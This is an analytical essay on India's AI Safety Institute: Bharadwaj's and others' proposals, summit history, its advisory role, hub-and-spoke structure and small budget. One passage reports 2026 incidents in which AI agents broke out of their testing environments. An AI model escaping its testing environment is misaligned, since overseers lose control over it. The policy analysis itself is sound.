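# Tejas Bharadwaj on the design and mandate of the India AI Safety Institute

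## The institute and what Bharadwaj has written about it

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025 to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence. The institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, which also covers computing power, AI models, data and skills. As of October 2026, the government had apparently not formally constituted it.

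Tejas Bharadwaj, a senior research analyst at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, argued for an Indian AI safety institute before the government took up the idea. He made the case in June 2024 with Amlan Mohanty, then a fellow at Carnegie India. In April 2026 he described how other countries' institutes had changed since. His pieces on the subject are short, and many of the more specific ideas about the Indian institute come from the government or other analysts.

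### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies and tests AI systems for risks and advises government, usually without power to regulate. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, add that it is usually publicly funded. Its staff give the government technical expertise, help policymakers develop risk-based strategies, and evaluate the safety of particular AI models.

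The summary of the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) also lists developing the science of measuring risk among the institute's tasks. This is less obvious than testing but hard to separate from it. A model that produces nothing dangerous in an afternoon of questioning may still produce something dangerous for a more patient user, so a clean result means little unless the testers know how much their method would have caught.

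According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the institutes concentrate on scientific evaluation, preferably before a company releases a model, and unlike regulators they do not enforce rules. The hope is that AI developers will cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them.

The label is used loosely, though. The AI Office acts as the European Union's institute and has legal powers under the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, while Mohanty and Bharadwaj note that the British institute had no regulatory powers. The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at one of its universities.

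### From Bletchley to Seoul

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed governments to agree on broad principles for AI at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The British government led work on a narrower problem, the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. In November 2023 it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the EU and 28 countries, including China, India and the United States, agreed on a declaration about the risks and opportunities of such models.

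The agreement on testing was the most important part of the Bletchley summit for the history of safety institutes. Before the summit, companies had briefed officials on the possible risks of their frontier models, and officials had relied largely on the companies' word. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. Bharadwaj later described the agreement in stronger terms, as state-led testing before deployment, including through partnerships with safety institutes, in his essay for *For People, Planet, and Progress*, the collection by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026). His description differs slightly from the companies' commitment, since an independent tester need not work for a government.

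Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to coordinate research and build the expertise to test frontier models, and by June 2024 its staff had tested five models. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the EU soon had institutes too, and commentators began to speak of a "Bletchley effect".

Britain and South Korea held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments there, and ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Through the network, governments would share testing resources, exchange findings and work together to monitor particular AI harms and incidents. Mohanty and Bharadwaj expected its success to depend heavily on interoperability, meaning whether countries could recognise and use each other's safety tests and frameworks despite the differences between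 their institutes.

India joined a ministerial statement that endorsed the idea of safety institutes, but it did not endorse the leaders' Seoul Declaration, which proposed the network, and it was not one of the ten countries behind the statement of intent. Mohanty and Bharadwaj saw the ministerial statement as a sign of political appetite for a national institute. That reading was fairly generous, because endorsing the idea did not oblige India to build anything, and Bharadwaj's own 2026 table of the summits lists India as a notable omission from the Seoul Declaration. Still, the government announced an institute about eight months after the ministerial statement, so the appetite seems to have existed.

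### The IndiaAI Mission and the announcement of January 2025

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for the IndiaAI Mission, and a division of the ministry called IndiaAI runs it. The Mission has several "pillars". The institute is part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which funds safety work.

Safety work under this pillar consists of projects. IndiaAI publishes a list of themes, outside organisations apply, and IndiaAI selects from the applications. By the end of January 2025 it had selected eight projects from a first call and opened a second to academic institutions, research organisations, startups and companies. The second call covered watermarking and labelling (marking AI-made content so that people can recognise it), ethical frameworks, risk assessment and management, and tools for stress-testing AI systems and detecting deepfakes.

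The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's official account, *India Takes the Lead* (2025), is dated 31 January 2025 but does not give the exact day of the announcement. Vaishnaw presented the institute together with several other measures, most of them about building AI rather than checking it: access to more than 18,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), a call for proposals for Indian foundation models, and funding for AI applications.

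The institute is meant to work with universities, startups, industry and government departments "towards ensuring safety, security and trust in AI". Its research is meant to use Indian datasets and fit India's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. It is to have a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a central office coordinates the work of partner organisations.

Some later accounts give a different starting date, including an analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which puts the launch in March 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake, because in June 2024 Mohanty and Bharadwaj called for a discussion of whether India needed such an institute. In October, *India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) still described India as "poised" to establish one, which people expected to become part of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar.

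The most likely explanation for the March 2024 date is that someone confused the institute with the Mission. Next IAS's *Designing India’s AI Safety Institute* (2025), a page for Indian civil service exam candidates, dates the Mission's launch to 7 March 2024. An exam-preparation site is a weak source for a date, but the case against a March 2024 launch of the institute doesn't depend on it.

It is harder to say when, or whether, the institute began to exist as an organisation. In September 2025, eight months after the announcement, *AI Governance in India* (Nandi, 2025) still referred to its "proposed establishment". In February 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau published a summary of the national AI guidelines, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), which lists an AI Safety Institute among the new national institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing. The Hindustan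 Times piece, with its demand that India "urgently get" an institute, appeared on 1 October 2026.

The most direct evidence comes from six days later, when Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, told an industry conference in New Delhi that 13 projects were in place under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that he said the Mission intended to increase the number after the "formal constitution" of the institute. That phrase is the newspaper's paraphrase and may refer only to a legal step. The Atlantic Council analysis describes a virtual institute whose separate cells already carry out specific mandates, so some work may go on under the institute's name without a formally constituted body. Either way, the formal step had still not been taken more than twenty months after the minister's announcement.

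The number of projects also supports this. The Atlantic Council analysis, which predates India's February 2026 AI summit, already counts thirteen. So the pillar grew from eight projects to thirteen in about a year and then, on these figures, stopped growing. This fits Shrivastava's remark that it would expand further after the institute was constituted.

One of the thirteen, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, concerns "machine unlearning", which means making an AI system forget wrong or harmful training data without retraining the whole system. Mayank Vatsa, a professor there, complained that India had "not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. If he is right, India has been funding safety research for well over a year without one of the basic tools a testing institute would need.

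### Bharadwaj's writings

AI safety institutes are something of a sideline for Bharadwaj. According to his Carnegie India profile, *Tejas Bharadwaj*, he works on space law and policy, military AI (including autonomous weapons), defence technology partnerships and cybersecurity. He trained as a lawyer, and in 2020 he won an award from the International Institute of Space Law for a paper on protecting dark skies from satellite constellations. His writing on AI governance includes two essays directly about safety institutes. An article on cybersecurity, published between them, is indirectly relevant.

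*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* appeared on 28 June 2024, seven months before the government's announcement. Mohanty is its first author and Bharadwaj its second, and the paper does not attribute any idea to just one of them. They trace how the institutes spread, compare the forms different countries chose, and argue that India should hold a "strategic dialogue" on the need for its own.

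On 1 September 2025 Carnegie India published *Mapping India's Cybersecurity Administration in 2025*, a sole-authored article by Bharadwaj on which Indian agencies handle which parts of cybersecurity. Bharadwaj (2025) explains that the article was prompted by a September 2024 change to the rules that divide government business among ministries. The change gave cybersecurity to MeitY, cyber crime to the Ministry of Home Affairs and telecom network security to the Department of Telecommunications, with the National Security Council Secretariat coordinating them all.

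In the article, Bharadwaj describes how ministries and agencies share responsibility for cybersecurity. He does not discuss the institute, but the article is easily mistaken for a source on it because he calls this arrangement a "hub and spoke" model, the same term the government uses for the institute. The article is still useful for what he thinks can go wrong with such a structure. He finds that the agencies' functions still overlap and that there is no explicit framework for coordinating them, but he also warns against centralising too much.

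His essay *The AI Safety Journey From Bletchley to Delhi* came out on 30 April 2026 in the collection by Singh and colleagues about India's AI summit that February. Bharadwaj follows AI safety through the four summits held by then, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and describes how the early institutes changed their purpose.

Six people are credited with the collection, but Bharadwaj wrote this essay alone and his colleagues wrote the others. Two of the projects they discuss have similar names. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh write about the Global AI Impact Commons, a repository of successful uses of AI. Bharadwaj writes about the AI Safety Commons, which a working group at the Delhi summit proposed as a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI systems.

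The 2026 essay does not mention the IndiaAI Safety Institute, although it appeared fifteen months after the announcement and discusses the British and American institutes at length. Bharadwaj also appears not to have published any article under his own name in 2025, at Carnegie India or in the press, that discusses the Indian institute. In his writing, he argues for having an institute and compares the models other countries have tried, but he does not give a detailed design for India's.

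The Carnegie India publication that comes closer to a design is *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), by Bharadwaj's colleague Rudra Chaudhuri. It appeared in September 2024, between Bharadwaj's essay with Mohanty and the government's announcement. After discussions with people in industry and government, Chaudhuri offered what he called "a set of loose thoughts" on what an Indian institute might look like. Bharadwaj's own pieces don't show whether he agrees with Chaudhuri's ideas.

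## What the institute should do and what powers it should have

Mohanty and Bharadwaj argue for an Indian institute in four short paragraphs at the end of their 2024 essay. They give several reasons for having one, but call only for a "strategic dialogue" on the question. They do not say what the institute should test or what it could do if a model failed.

### The argument of June 2024

The argument starts from the IndiaAI Mission, whose seventh pillar is safety. Mohanty and Bharadwaj add that this pillar is central to the Indian debate on regulating AI. The pillar shows that the government had already committed itself to safety work, but not that it needed a new organisation to do it. MeitY has run the pillar for about two years without one.

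They point out that Indian safety tools and frameworks were already in development, and suggest that an institute could give this work expertise and institutional backing. In a written answer to parliament in December 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed the eight projects chosen by then. For example, the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee was working on synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets, and Civic Data Labs was building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms.

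Mohanty and Bharadwaj assert that an institute is needed to back such projects but don't argue for it. They don't say what expertise the developers lacked, and three of the eight projects already had a government standards body, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, as a partner. A better argument, which they don't make, is that eight teams working separately are unlikely to arrive at a common way of testing a model.

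Their claim about industry has the least support. They write that the private sector "will likely support" a national institute because Indian testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation and promote interoperability across international markets, but they name no company or industry body that had said so. The market benefit is clear, since a company could test its product once instead of once per country if foreign institutes accepted Indian test results. They don't explain how testing would hold off regulation. Presumably a government that can examine a model itself has less need to write broad rules in advance. But testing could also encourage regulation, since a safety rule is much easier to enforce once a reliable test exists.

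Some interoperability is possible without an institute. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) presents safety and fairness tests for Indian languages and culture, built on Inspect, the British institute's open testing platform. Simple rules, such as keyword matching, score the clear answers, and a small language model judges the rest. Given these tests, which appeared in July 2026, Mayank Vatsa's complaint about the lack of an Indian benchmark also seems overstated, unless he meant an official one.

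Finally, Mohanty and Bharadwaj argue that an institute "would ensure India's continued involvement" in the international talks, including at the next summit, in France. They cite India's signing of the Bletchley declaration and its support for the Seoul ministerial statement. But India did both without an institute, and in February 2026 it hosted a summit without a formally constituted one, so evidently a country does not need an institute to be invited.

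The argument works better for the technical network than for the summits. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists nine countries and the EU as members of the network, including Kenya but not India. The Hindustan Times opinion piece of October 2026 similarly warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. This is a reason for India to have people who can take part in technical work, and an institute is the obvious place to employ them.

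### The models India could choose from

Mohanty and Bharadwaj compare the foreign institutes of mid-2024 by where governments had put them and whether they had legal powers.

Each location had its advantages. Sahiba notes that NIST, the standards agency that housed the American institute, brought more than 280 organisations into a consortium to develop guidelines. Singapore used a university centre, so it did not have to build a new organisation. Britain built a new one within government, which Sahiba likens to a startup because of its flexible staffing.

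Unlike the other institutes, the EU's AI Office can investigate breaches of the AI Act, request information from model providers and impose sanctions, according to Sridhar (2024) in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*. The British institute still has no such powers. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block its release, and companies can stop cooperating at any time.

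Mohanty and Bharadwaj don't rank these arrangements, and they leave both choices open for India. Their reasons lean towards a body that industry welcomes and that helps to ward off burdensome regulation, which would hardly look like the AI Office. But this is an inference from their argument, and they never say that the Indian institute should be purely advisory.

### Chaudhuri's alternative

Rudra Chaudhuri was more willing to say what India should build. His September 2024 essay describes Indian opinion as split. One group thought an institute set up on India's terms could encourage other developing countries to follow, and could supply testing skills the government didn't necessarily have. The other group asked whether it would become "yet another bureaucracy for regulation" in a field already crowded with ministries, and whether India was considering an institute only because the West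 wanted it to.

Chaudhuri says he often heard these doubts, including from people in industry, which is some evidence against Mohanty and Bharadwaj's prediction that the private sector would be in favour. He thinks much of the scepticism came from seeing the existing institutes as essentially rule-making bodies, which for the most part they weren't. Mohanty and Bharadwaj attribute legal powers only to the AI Office, so their comparison might have reassured some of the people Chaudhuri spoke to.

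He would give the new body no regulatory role and leave regulation to the ministries and committees already responsible for it. The body, which Chaudhuri says "does not even need to be called an institute", could be based in a leading technology university or in an incubation hub for projects with a social purpose. It would offer laboratories to people working on uses of AI in agriculture, water or health, and technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work alongside others from Germany and the United States. The government would provide cheap computing power, and researchers would adapt open-source language models using data from India and similar countries.

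This would address the worry about bureaucracy, but it is mostly a plan for building useful AI. Chaudhuri says the body should meet the safety needs set out in the Bletchley Declaration, but he doesn't say who would test models or for what. A laboratory that adapts a language model for farmers may learn a good deal about how such a model fails in villages, but it is less likely to find out whether a new frontier model can help someone carry out a cyberattack unless someone there is assigned to test for that.

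Despite their difference in tone, both essays present an institute as a source of technical expertise for government and a way for India to influence international norms. Both also want to avoid heavy regulation, although only Chaudhuri turns this into a rule about the institute's powers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj's comparison includes a precedent for his preferred home for the institute, since Singapore had already put its own in a university. The essays differ mainly on how closely India should follow other countries. Mohanty and Bharadwaj want frameworks compatible with those of foreign institutes, while Chaudhuri asks why India needs to follow any existing model.

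### The consultation of October 2024

On 7 October 2024 MeitY held a preliminary meeting on the proposed institute. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at the ministry and head of the IndiaAI Mission, chaired it. Odisha Bytes' *Indian Govt Mulls Setting Up An Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* says that the institute would help set standards, frameworks and guidelines but would not act as a regulator. The article relays a Hindustan Times report based on six people aware of the matter.

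MeitY had sent out questions beforehand about the institute's core objectives, structure and partners. It also asked how the institute could develop safety tools for India's particular problems, and how to win support and work with institutes abroad. The ministry did not ask what powers the institute should have, so it seems to have taken a position on the most contentious part of the design before hearing from anyone.

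The recipients included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with three industry associations, several Indian Institutes of Technology, two consulting or policy firms and two civil society organisations. Sanzgiri (2024), in *BSA Provides Guidance on India AI Safety Institute*, gives the same names. Carnegie India is not among them, though neither list is described as complete.

The Digital Empowerment Foundation, one of the civil society organisations, works with marginalised communities and published its answers in *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024). It asks the institute to prioritise data quality, human values and ethics. It also wants civil society organisations to have at least 20 percent of the representation, and the institute to run schemes through which third parties can test Indian and foreign systems.

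Its boldest idea is that every AI innovation should have its own safety committee, modelled on the committees that handle harassment complaints in Indian workplaces. Each would include an outside member with a record in ethical AI, and the institute would keep a database of suitable people. A developer would need the committee's clearance before deploying the technology. This amounts to a licensing system, although the foundation doesn't call it one or say what would happen to a developer who ignored the committee.

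Sahiba's employer, The Dialogue, also received the questions. Two weeks after the meeting, she argued in her own article for an advisory institute that concentrates on how particular industries, such as health care, finance and logistics, use AI. It would have a hub-and-spoke structure, with civil society among the spokes.

The law firm Ikigai Law held a separate roundtable with more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. According to the firm, the participants agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers. They wanted it to develop evaluation methods, promote voluntary standards and build safety benchmarks for Indian conditions. They also wanted developers to keep checking systems after release. The agreement carries some weight because of the range of guests, but the firm advises technology companies and chose whom to invite.

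In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, a member of parliament's upper house, asked the government whether it envisaged the institute as "an advisor and not a regulator" and how it would choose the institute's members. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology replied with several pages on AI skills, computing power and the locations of 27 planned data laboratories. On the institute, the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, said only that the government had consulted a diverse group about its framework, scope and operational model.

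### How the announcement compares with the proposals

The minister announced the institute about six weeks later. The table sets the main proposals beside the IndiaAI account of what he announced.

| Proposal | Who made it | The announcement of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Indian safety tools | Mohanty and Bharadwaj | Included, with research based on Indian datasets |
| Capacity to test AI models | Mohanty and Bharadwaj | Partly: a call for stress-testing tools, but no stated duty to test models |
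| Standards that work across borders | Mohanty and Bharadwaj; Ikigai Law | No mention |
| A base in a university or incubator | Chaudhuri | Partly: the Mission incubates the institute, and universities join as partners |
| Separation from regulation | Chaudhuri; Ikigai Law | No mention of powers, for or against |
| Laboratories open to foreign technologists | Chaudhuri | No mention |
| A fifth of representation for civil society | Digital Empowerment Foundation | No mention of civil society among the partners |
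| A safety committee to clear each deployment | Digital Empowerment Foundation | No mention |
| Safety work by industry | Sahiba | No industry singled out, though an earlier project covers bias in health care |
| Hub-and-spoke structure | Sahiba; Ikigai Law | Included |

The decision matches Mohanty and Bharadwaj's essay most closely on Indian tools. This is poor evidence that they influenced the decision, since they wrote that such tools were already being developed. Neither the announcement nor the parliamentary answer mentions their essay or Chaudhuri's.

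The first eight projects covered machine unlearning, synthetic data, bias, explainability (showing why a system gave a particular answer), privacy, fairness certification, auditing and governance testing. Like the themes of the second call, most of these concern problems that ordinary AI users already face, which shows what kind of safety work the government had in mind. The project closest to the British institute's work is Track-LLM, a governance-testing project at the university Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham that includes risk assessment for large language models.

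Paying others to build tools is also different from testing models. A team can deliver a good stress-testing tool even if nobody is responsible for running it on the next frontier model or getting access to that model. Mohanty and Bharadwaj's argument depends on national testing capacity, and the announcement is vaguest about that capacity.

### The proposals in The Hindu

*Designing India's AI Safety Institute*, published in *The Hindu* on 5 March 2025, contains more specific ideas about the institute's international work. Several exam-preparation companies summarised it, but the summaries by Vision IAS and Vajiram and Ravi name no author. Nothing connects the article to Bharadwaj, so its proposals should not be credited to him.

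Bharadwaj proposes a standard international taxonomy of AI risks, with agreed categories and definitions. Engineers, lawyers, social scientists and policymakers currently use different terms for the same risks, which makes it harder for them to assess a system together. A shared taxonomy would also help with interoperability, because two institutes can't usefully compare results on "bias" if they measure different things.

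A list agreed between governments could still miss what matters most in India. *Astra* (2026) argues that safety taxonomies should explicitly include caste, religion and geography, because global AI systems often contain biases that fit Indian society poorly. It also describes harms in which people miss out on a benefit, such as when a welfare system overlooks eligible households. India could propose these categories for the international list or keep an Indian supplement to it. The supplement would be quicker, but foreign institutes would have no reason to test for anything in it.

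The article also calls for a system through which institutes would notify each other of powerful AI models, including their purposes and possible risks. India could then prepare its digital infrastructure before such a model came into wide use. But an institute can pass on only what it knows. If disclosure by developers is voluntary, the system will work best for the most cooperative companies, which are probably not the ones governments most need to hear about. Confidentiality could also be a problem, since a company may trust one government with details of an unreleased model but not want it to share them with others.

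Within India, Bharadwaj gives priority to inaccurate and discriminatory AI, which he considers a greater danger there because of the country's many languages, social inequality and uneven digital literacy. He mentions Karya, a startup through which people in rural communities produce datasets in Indian languages. This part of the proposal closely fits the official mandate.

### Advice or enforcement

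In October 2024, Sriya Sridhar, a legal academic in Chennai, made the strongest objection to a purely advisory institute. She argues that if companies may ignore its standards, the result is much like self-regulation, and companies that don't answer to the public end up deciding which risks matter. She cites India's light approach to data protection and the rising average cost of data breaches there. That cost is weak evidence, since it can rise for reasons unrelated to the law. She argues more convincingly that an advisory body works well alongside a regulator that can act on its advice, and that India had no regulator working on AI enforcement.

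India has since filled this gap only in part. The national AI guidelines, as summarised by Lukmaan IAS, another exam-preparation site, make the institute the "technical anchor" for research, safety testing and standards. Enforcement stays with the banking, securities, telecoms and other sector regulators. This is close to the division that Chaudhuri recommended. It makes sense for a bank's lending model, which already has a regulator, but it is less clear who would act on a bad test result for a general-purpose chatbot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes India as having no AI regulator and no AI-specific powers.

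A government white paper goes a little further. According to New Kerala, it says the institute should produce risk reports and "compliance reviews" to inform policy decisions, and develop tools for authenticating content and dealing with bias and cybersecurity. A review that only informs policy carries no penalty, although a compliance review sounds like a regulator's job.

By mid-2026 the government itself had begun to favour binding rules. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would bind AI platforms without stifling innovation, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He said that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was now regulating access to certain frontier models.

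That summer, a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their testing environments added to the pressure. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate in India over binding oversight and independent testing. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) call for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on who may access them.

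On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that only months earlier the government had seen no need for a law covering all sectors.

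Mohanty and Bharadwaj hoped a national institute would help counteract burdensome regulation. Their idea remains untested because India has turned towards regulation before properly setting up the institute. A law would also change the choice they left open, because somebody would have to check whether companies comply. The institute could test for a separate regulator and remain advisory, or it could gain its own powers and become more like the AI Office. Vaishnaw had promised the consultation paper within a month, but it was late by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

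## How the hub-and-spoke structure works and who pays

Under the official design, the spokes are universities, research bodies and companies, which do most of the institute's technical work. The IndiaAI Mission incubates the hub that coordinates them. An organisation can take part by winning funding for a particular project or by joining as a partner.

### Projects and partners

IndiaAI had chosen the first eight projects by December 2024, the month before the minister announced the institute, so these teams had applied to a research programme rather than to an institute. In its account of the announcement, IndiaAI expected research institutions and private companies to join the hub and take up projects under the same pillar.

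On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI also invited organisations to become partners of the institute. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The institute would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise and the areas they had offered to cover, and could change their tasks as needs changed. Universities, research institutes, startups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had AI expertise and suitable infrastructure. Government grant terms applied. IndiaAI later extended the 9 June deadline by a month.

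Without its cells, the institute would be little more than a grant programme. A project team must deliver a particular product to the government, such as a toolkit for auditing algorithms, and could reasonably continue that work if a company released a worrying new model. A cell is more flexible, so the hub could ask it to examine the model.

The call for partners also gives the institute a fuller mandate than the January announcement did. The institute is to drive research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems; write frameworks and guidelines; run training; and prepare India for "next-generation AI systems". This mandate comes closer to covering tests of frontier models, but IndiaAI still doesn't say that anyone must test a model before or after its release.

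Partners do the work assigned to them, and the call gives them no share in running the institute. Participants at Ikigai Law's 2024 roundtable had suggested looser arrangements. Several favoured a hub with spokes that would bring in different regions and specialists in fields such as farming and health, and some also discussed a consortium in which universities, companies and government bodies would pool their expertise. Trusts can apply, so the call is open to some of the civil society organisations that Sahiba wanted among the spokes, but its requirement for technical expertise and infrastructure probably excludes many of them.

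### Machine unlearning at IIT Jodhpur

The machine unlearning project at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur shows how much the public can learn about a funded project. IndiaAI offered machine unlearning as a theme in its first call, and IIT Jodhpur won with its proposal "Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models", according to MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a parliamentary answer. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses.

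Suppose such a model has learned someone's medical record. The developer could retrain the model without the record, but that is very expensive for a large model. Changing the trained model directly is difficult because the record isn't stored in one place, and a model that refuses to repeat the record may still reveal it when someone words the question differently. To show convincingly that the removal worked, the developer therefore has to test whether the information is gone and whether the model still works properly on everything else.

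MeitY's answer gives the project's theme, title and host, but not its grant, deadline or expected output. In late 2025 Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council called the project a "unique contribution" to the field and thought the government would probably demonstrate some of the pillar's projects at the February 2026 summit. She described the method but no results. The Business Standard report of October 2026, which quotes an IIT Jodhpur professor, doesn't mention a finished unlearning tool either. The team may well have published papers, but these accounts don't show what the government got for its money.

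### The institute's place in the national guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines place the institute within a larger structure. A committee appointed by MeitY wrote them, and the government published them in November 2025. The full text, released through the Press Information Bureau, includes seven principles that the committee adapted from a central bank report on AI in finance. One, "Innovation over Restraint", favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

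The committee thought existing laws could deal with many AI risks. For example, the Information Technology Act already covers the use of deepfakes to impersonate people. But the committee still wanted an urgent review to find gaps in the law. It also recommended giving developers access to reliable evaluation datasets and computing power for safety tests.

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, supported by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. According to the Press Information Bureau's summary of the guidelines, the safety institute "should be resourced to provide technical expertise". The government's white paper is more ambitious. Public TV reports that it gives the institute the main responsibility for testing AI systems throughout the economy and "ensuring the safety" of those systems. Without powers, an institute can evaluate and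 test systems, but it can hardly ensure they are safe.

The government has since set up an AI Governance and Economic Group. Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs it, and its members come from policy, science, security and economic bodies, according to The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. It appears to be the group that the committee recommended to coordinate ministries, with the effect of AI on jobs added to its remit. The institute that should give the group technical advice apparently does not formally exist.

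### Bharadwaj on the cybersecurity hub

Bharadwaj's only detailed discussion of a hub-and-spoke structure is in his September 2025 article on cybersecurity, which is not about the AI institute.

In Bharadwaj's article, the hub is the National Security Council Secretariat and the spokes are ministries and their agencies. The Secretariat coordinates national security policy under the prime minister's office. Before the 2024 change to the rules on government business, no ministry had sole charge of cybersecurity, which led to disputes over jurisdiction. The Home Ministry, for example, reportedly tried to claim CERT-In, MeitY's agency for responding to computer security incidents.

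The new rules made the ministries' duties clearer, but Bharadwaj doubts that they settle who has authority. In 2023 a parliamentary committee had recommended a "centralized overarching authority" for cybersecurity, and he finds it unclear whether the Secretariat will take on that role or just continue to coordinate.

He also finds that the agencies still duplicate each other's work. CERT-In watches for threats to systems such as power and telecoms, and so do a telecoms security centre and a separate agency for critical infrastructure. It is unclear how these bodies would work together if someone attacked a critical telecoms network, because ministries and agencies have no explicit framework for coordinating.

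Bharadwaj has reservations about the parliamentary committee's solution. Separate agencies can act quickly without waiting for instructions from the top, which he considers useful in a country as large as India. He warns that too much centralisation could disrupt cooperation across government, and suggests that a "unified but differentiated responsibility" shared by government, businesses and universities might work better.

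### Whether the AI institute could have the same problems

The institute's hub should have less trouble exercising authority over its partners than the Secretariat has in cybersecurity, where it has to coordinate ministries with their own budgets and legal duties. The hub would assign the work, and the partners would depend on government grants, so a university that wanted to remain a partner would have good reason to cooperate.

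The hub would have much less authority over everyone else. If a cell found that a bank's lending model discriminated by caste, the institute could tell the financial regulator but couldn't force the regulator or the bank to act. The new coordinating group might help, since a minister chairs it, but someone would first have to bring it the problem.

Some of the projects already overlap. Four of the first eight concern bias, fairness or algorithm auditing. In *Is India ready for AI?* (2026), an article in National Herald, the lawyer Nandita Haksar cites a test in which GPT-4 matched Indian names to jobs. The model gave jobs such as scientist and dentist to a woman with a privileged-caste surname, and manual scavenger and plumber to a woman whose surname marked her as Dalit, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Any of the four teams could reasonably investigate this bias, but no team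 is clearly responsible for doing so.

Some overlap is useful, because two teams that test the same model independently can catch each other's mistakes. Overlap between ministries is more awkward. Nandi notes that the Department of Telecommunications' Telecommunication Engineering Centre already has a 2023 standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems. The institute, under MeitY, is supposed to create its own frameworks. The centre works on some of the funded projects, so the two bodies should at least know about each other's work, but a developer could still face two government definitions of a fair system.

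The rules for coordination also seem incomplete. IndiaAI's public notice covers how the institute will divide work among the cells and refers applicants to longer guidelines. It does not cover what happens if two cells disagree about a model, or who decides whether to publish a result that embarrasses a company or a ministry. These questions will matter more if the cells begin to test commercial products.

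Too much centralisation may be the more immediate problem. IndiaAI chooses the themes and projects, and the institute it incubates would assign the partners' work. Shrivastava's remark in October 2026 suggests that new projects cannot start until the institute is formally constituted. If so, a delay at the hub is already holding up research that universities could do without the hub.

### The money

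Mohanty and Bharadwaj say that such institutes are usually publicly funded, but they don't discuss funding further or suggest a budget for India's.

The Cabinet approved Rs 10,371.92 crore for the whole IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees. On 7 February 2025, a week after the institute was announced, MeitY gave parliament the following division of the money over five years.

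| Part of the Mission | Rs crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets about 0.2% of the Mission's budget. Its allocation was worth roughly $2.3 million at the exchange rate of the time, or less than $500,000 a year. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingency. In the same answer, MeitY reported that BharatGen, a separate government-backed project to build language models, had Rs 235.16 crore, more than eleven times the safety pillar's allocation.

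If the pillar's budget were divided equally among the thirteen projects, each would get about Rs 1.6 crore, or some $180,000. The real average is probably lower, because the budget also covers guidelines and self-assessment checklists, and presumably the hub and the partners' cells. A grant of this size could support a few researchers at an Indian university for several years, but it would cover little of the cost of regularly testing frontier models, which needs experienced engineers and a lot of computing power.

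The institute doesn't seem to have brought any new money. The Mission's total was the same in February 2025 as in March 2024. MeitY's answer describes the safety pillar and its eight projects but doesn't mention the institute. A later budget may have changed this, particularly since the guidelines recommend giving the institute resources.

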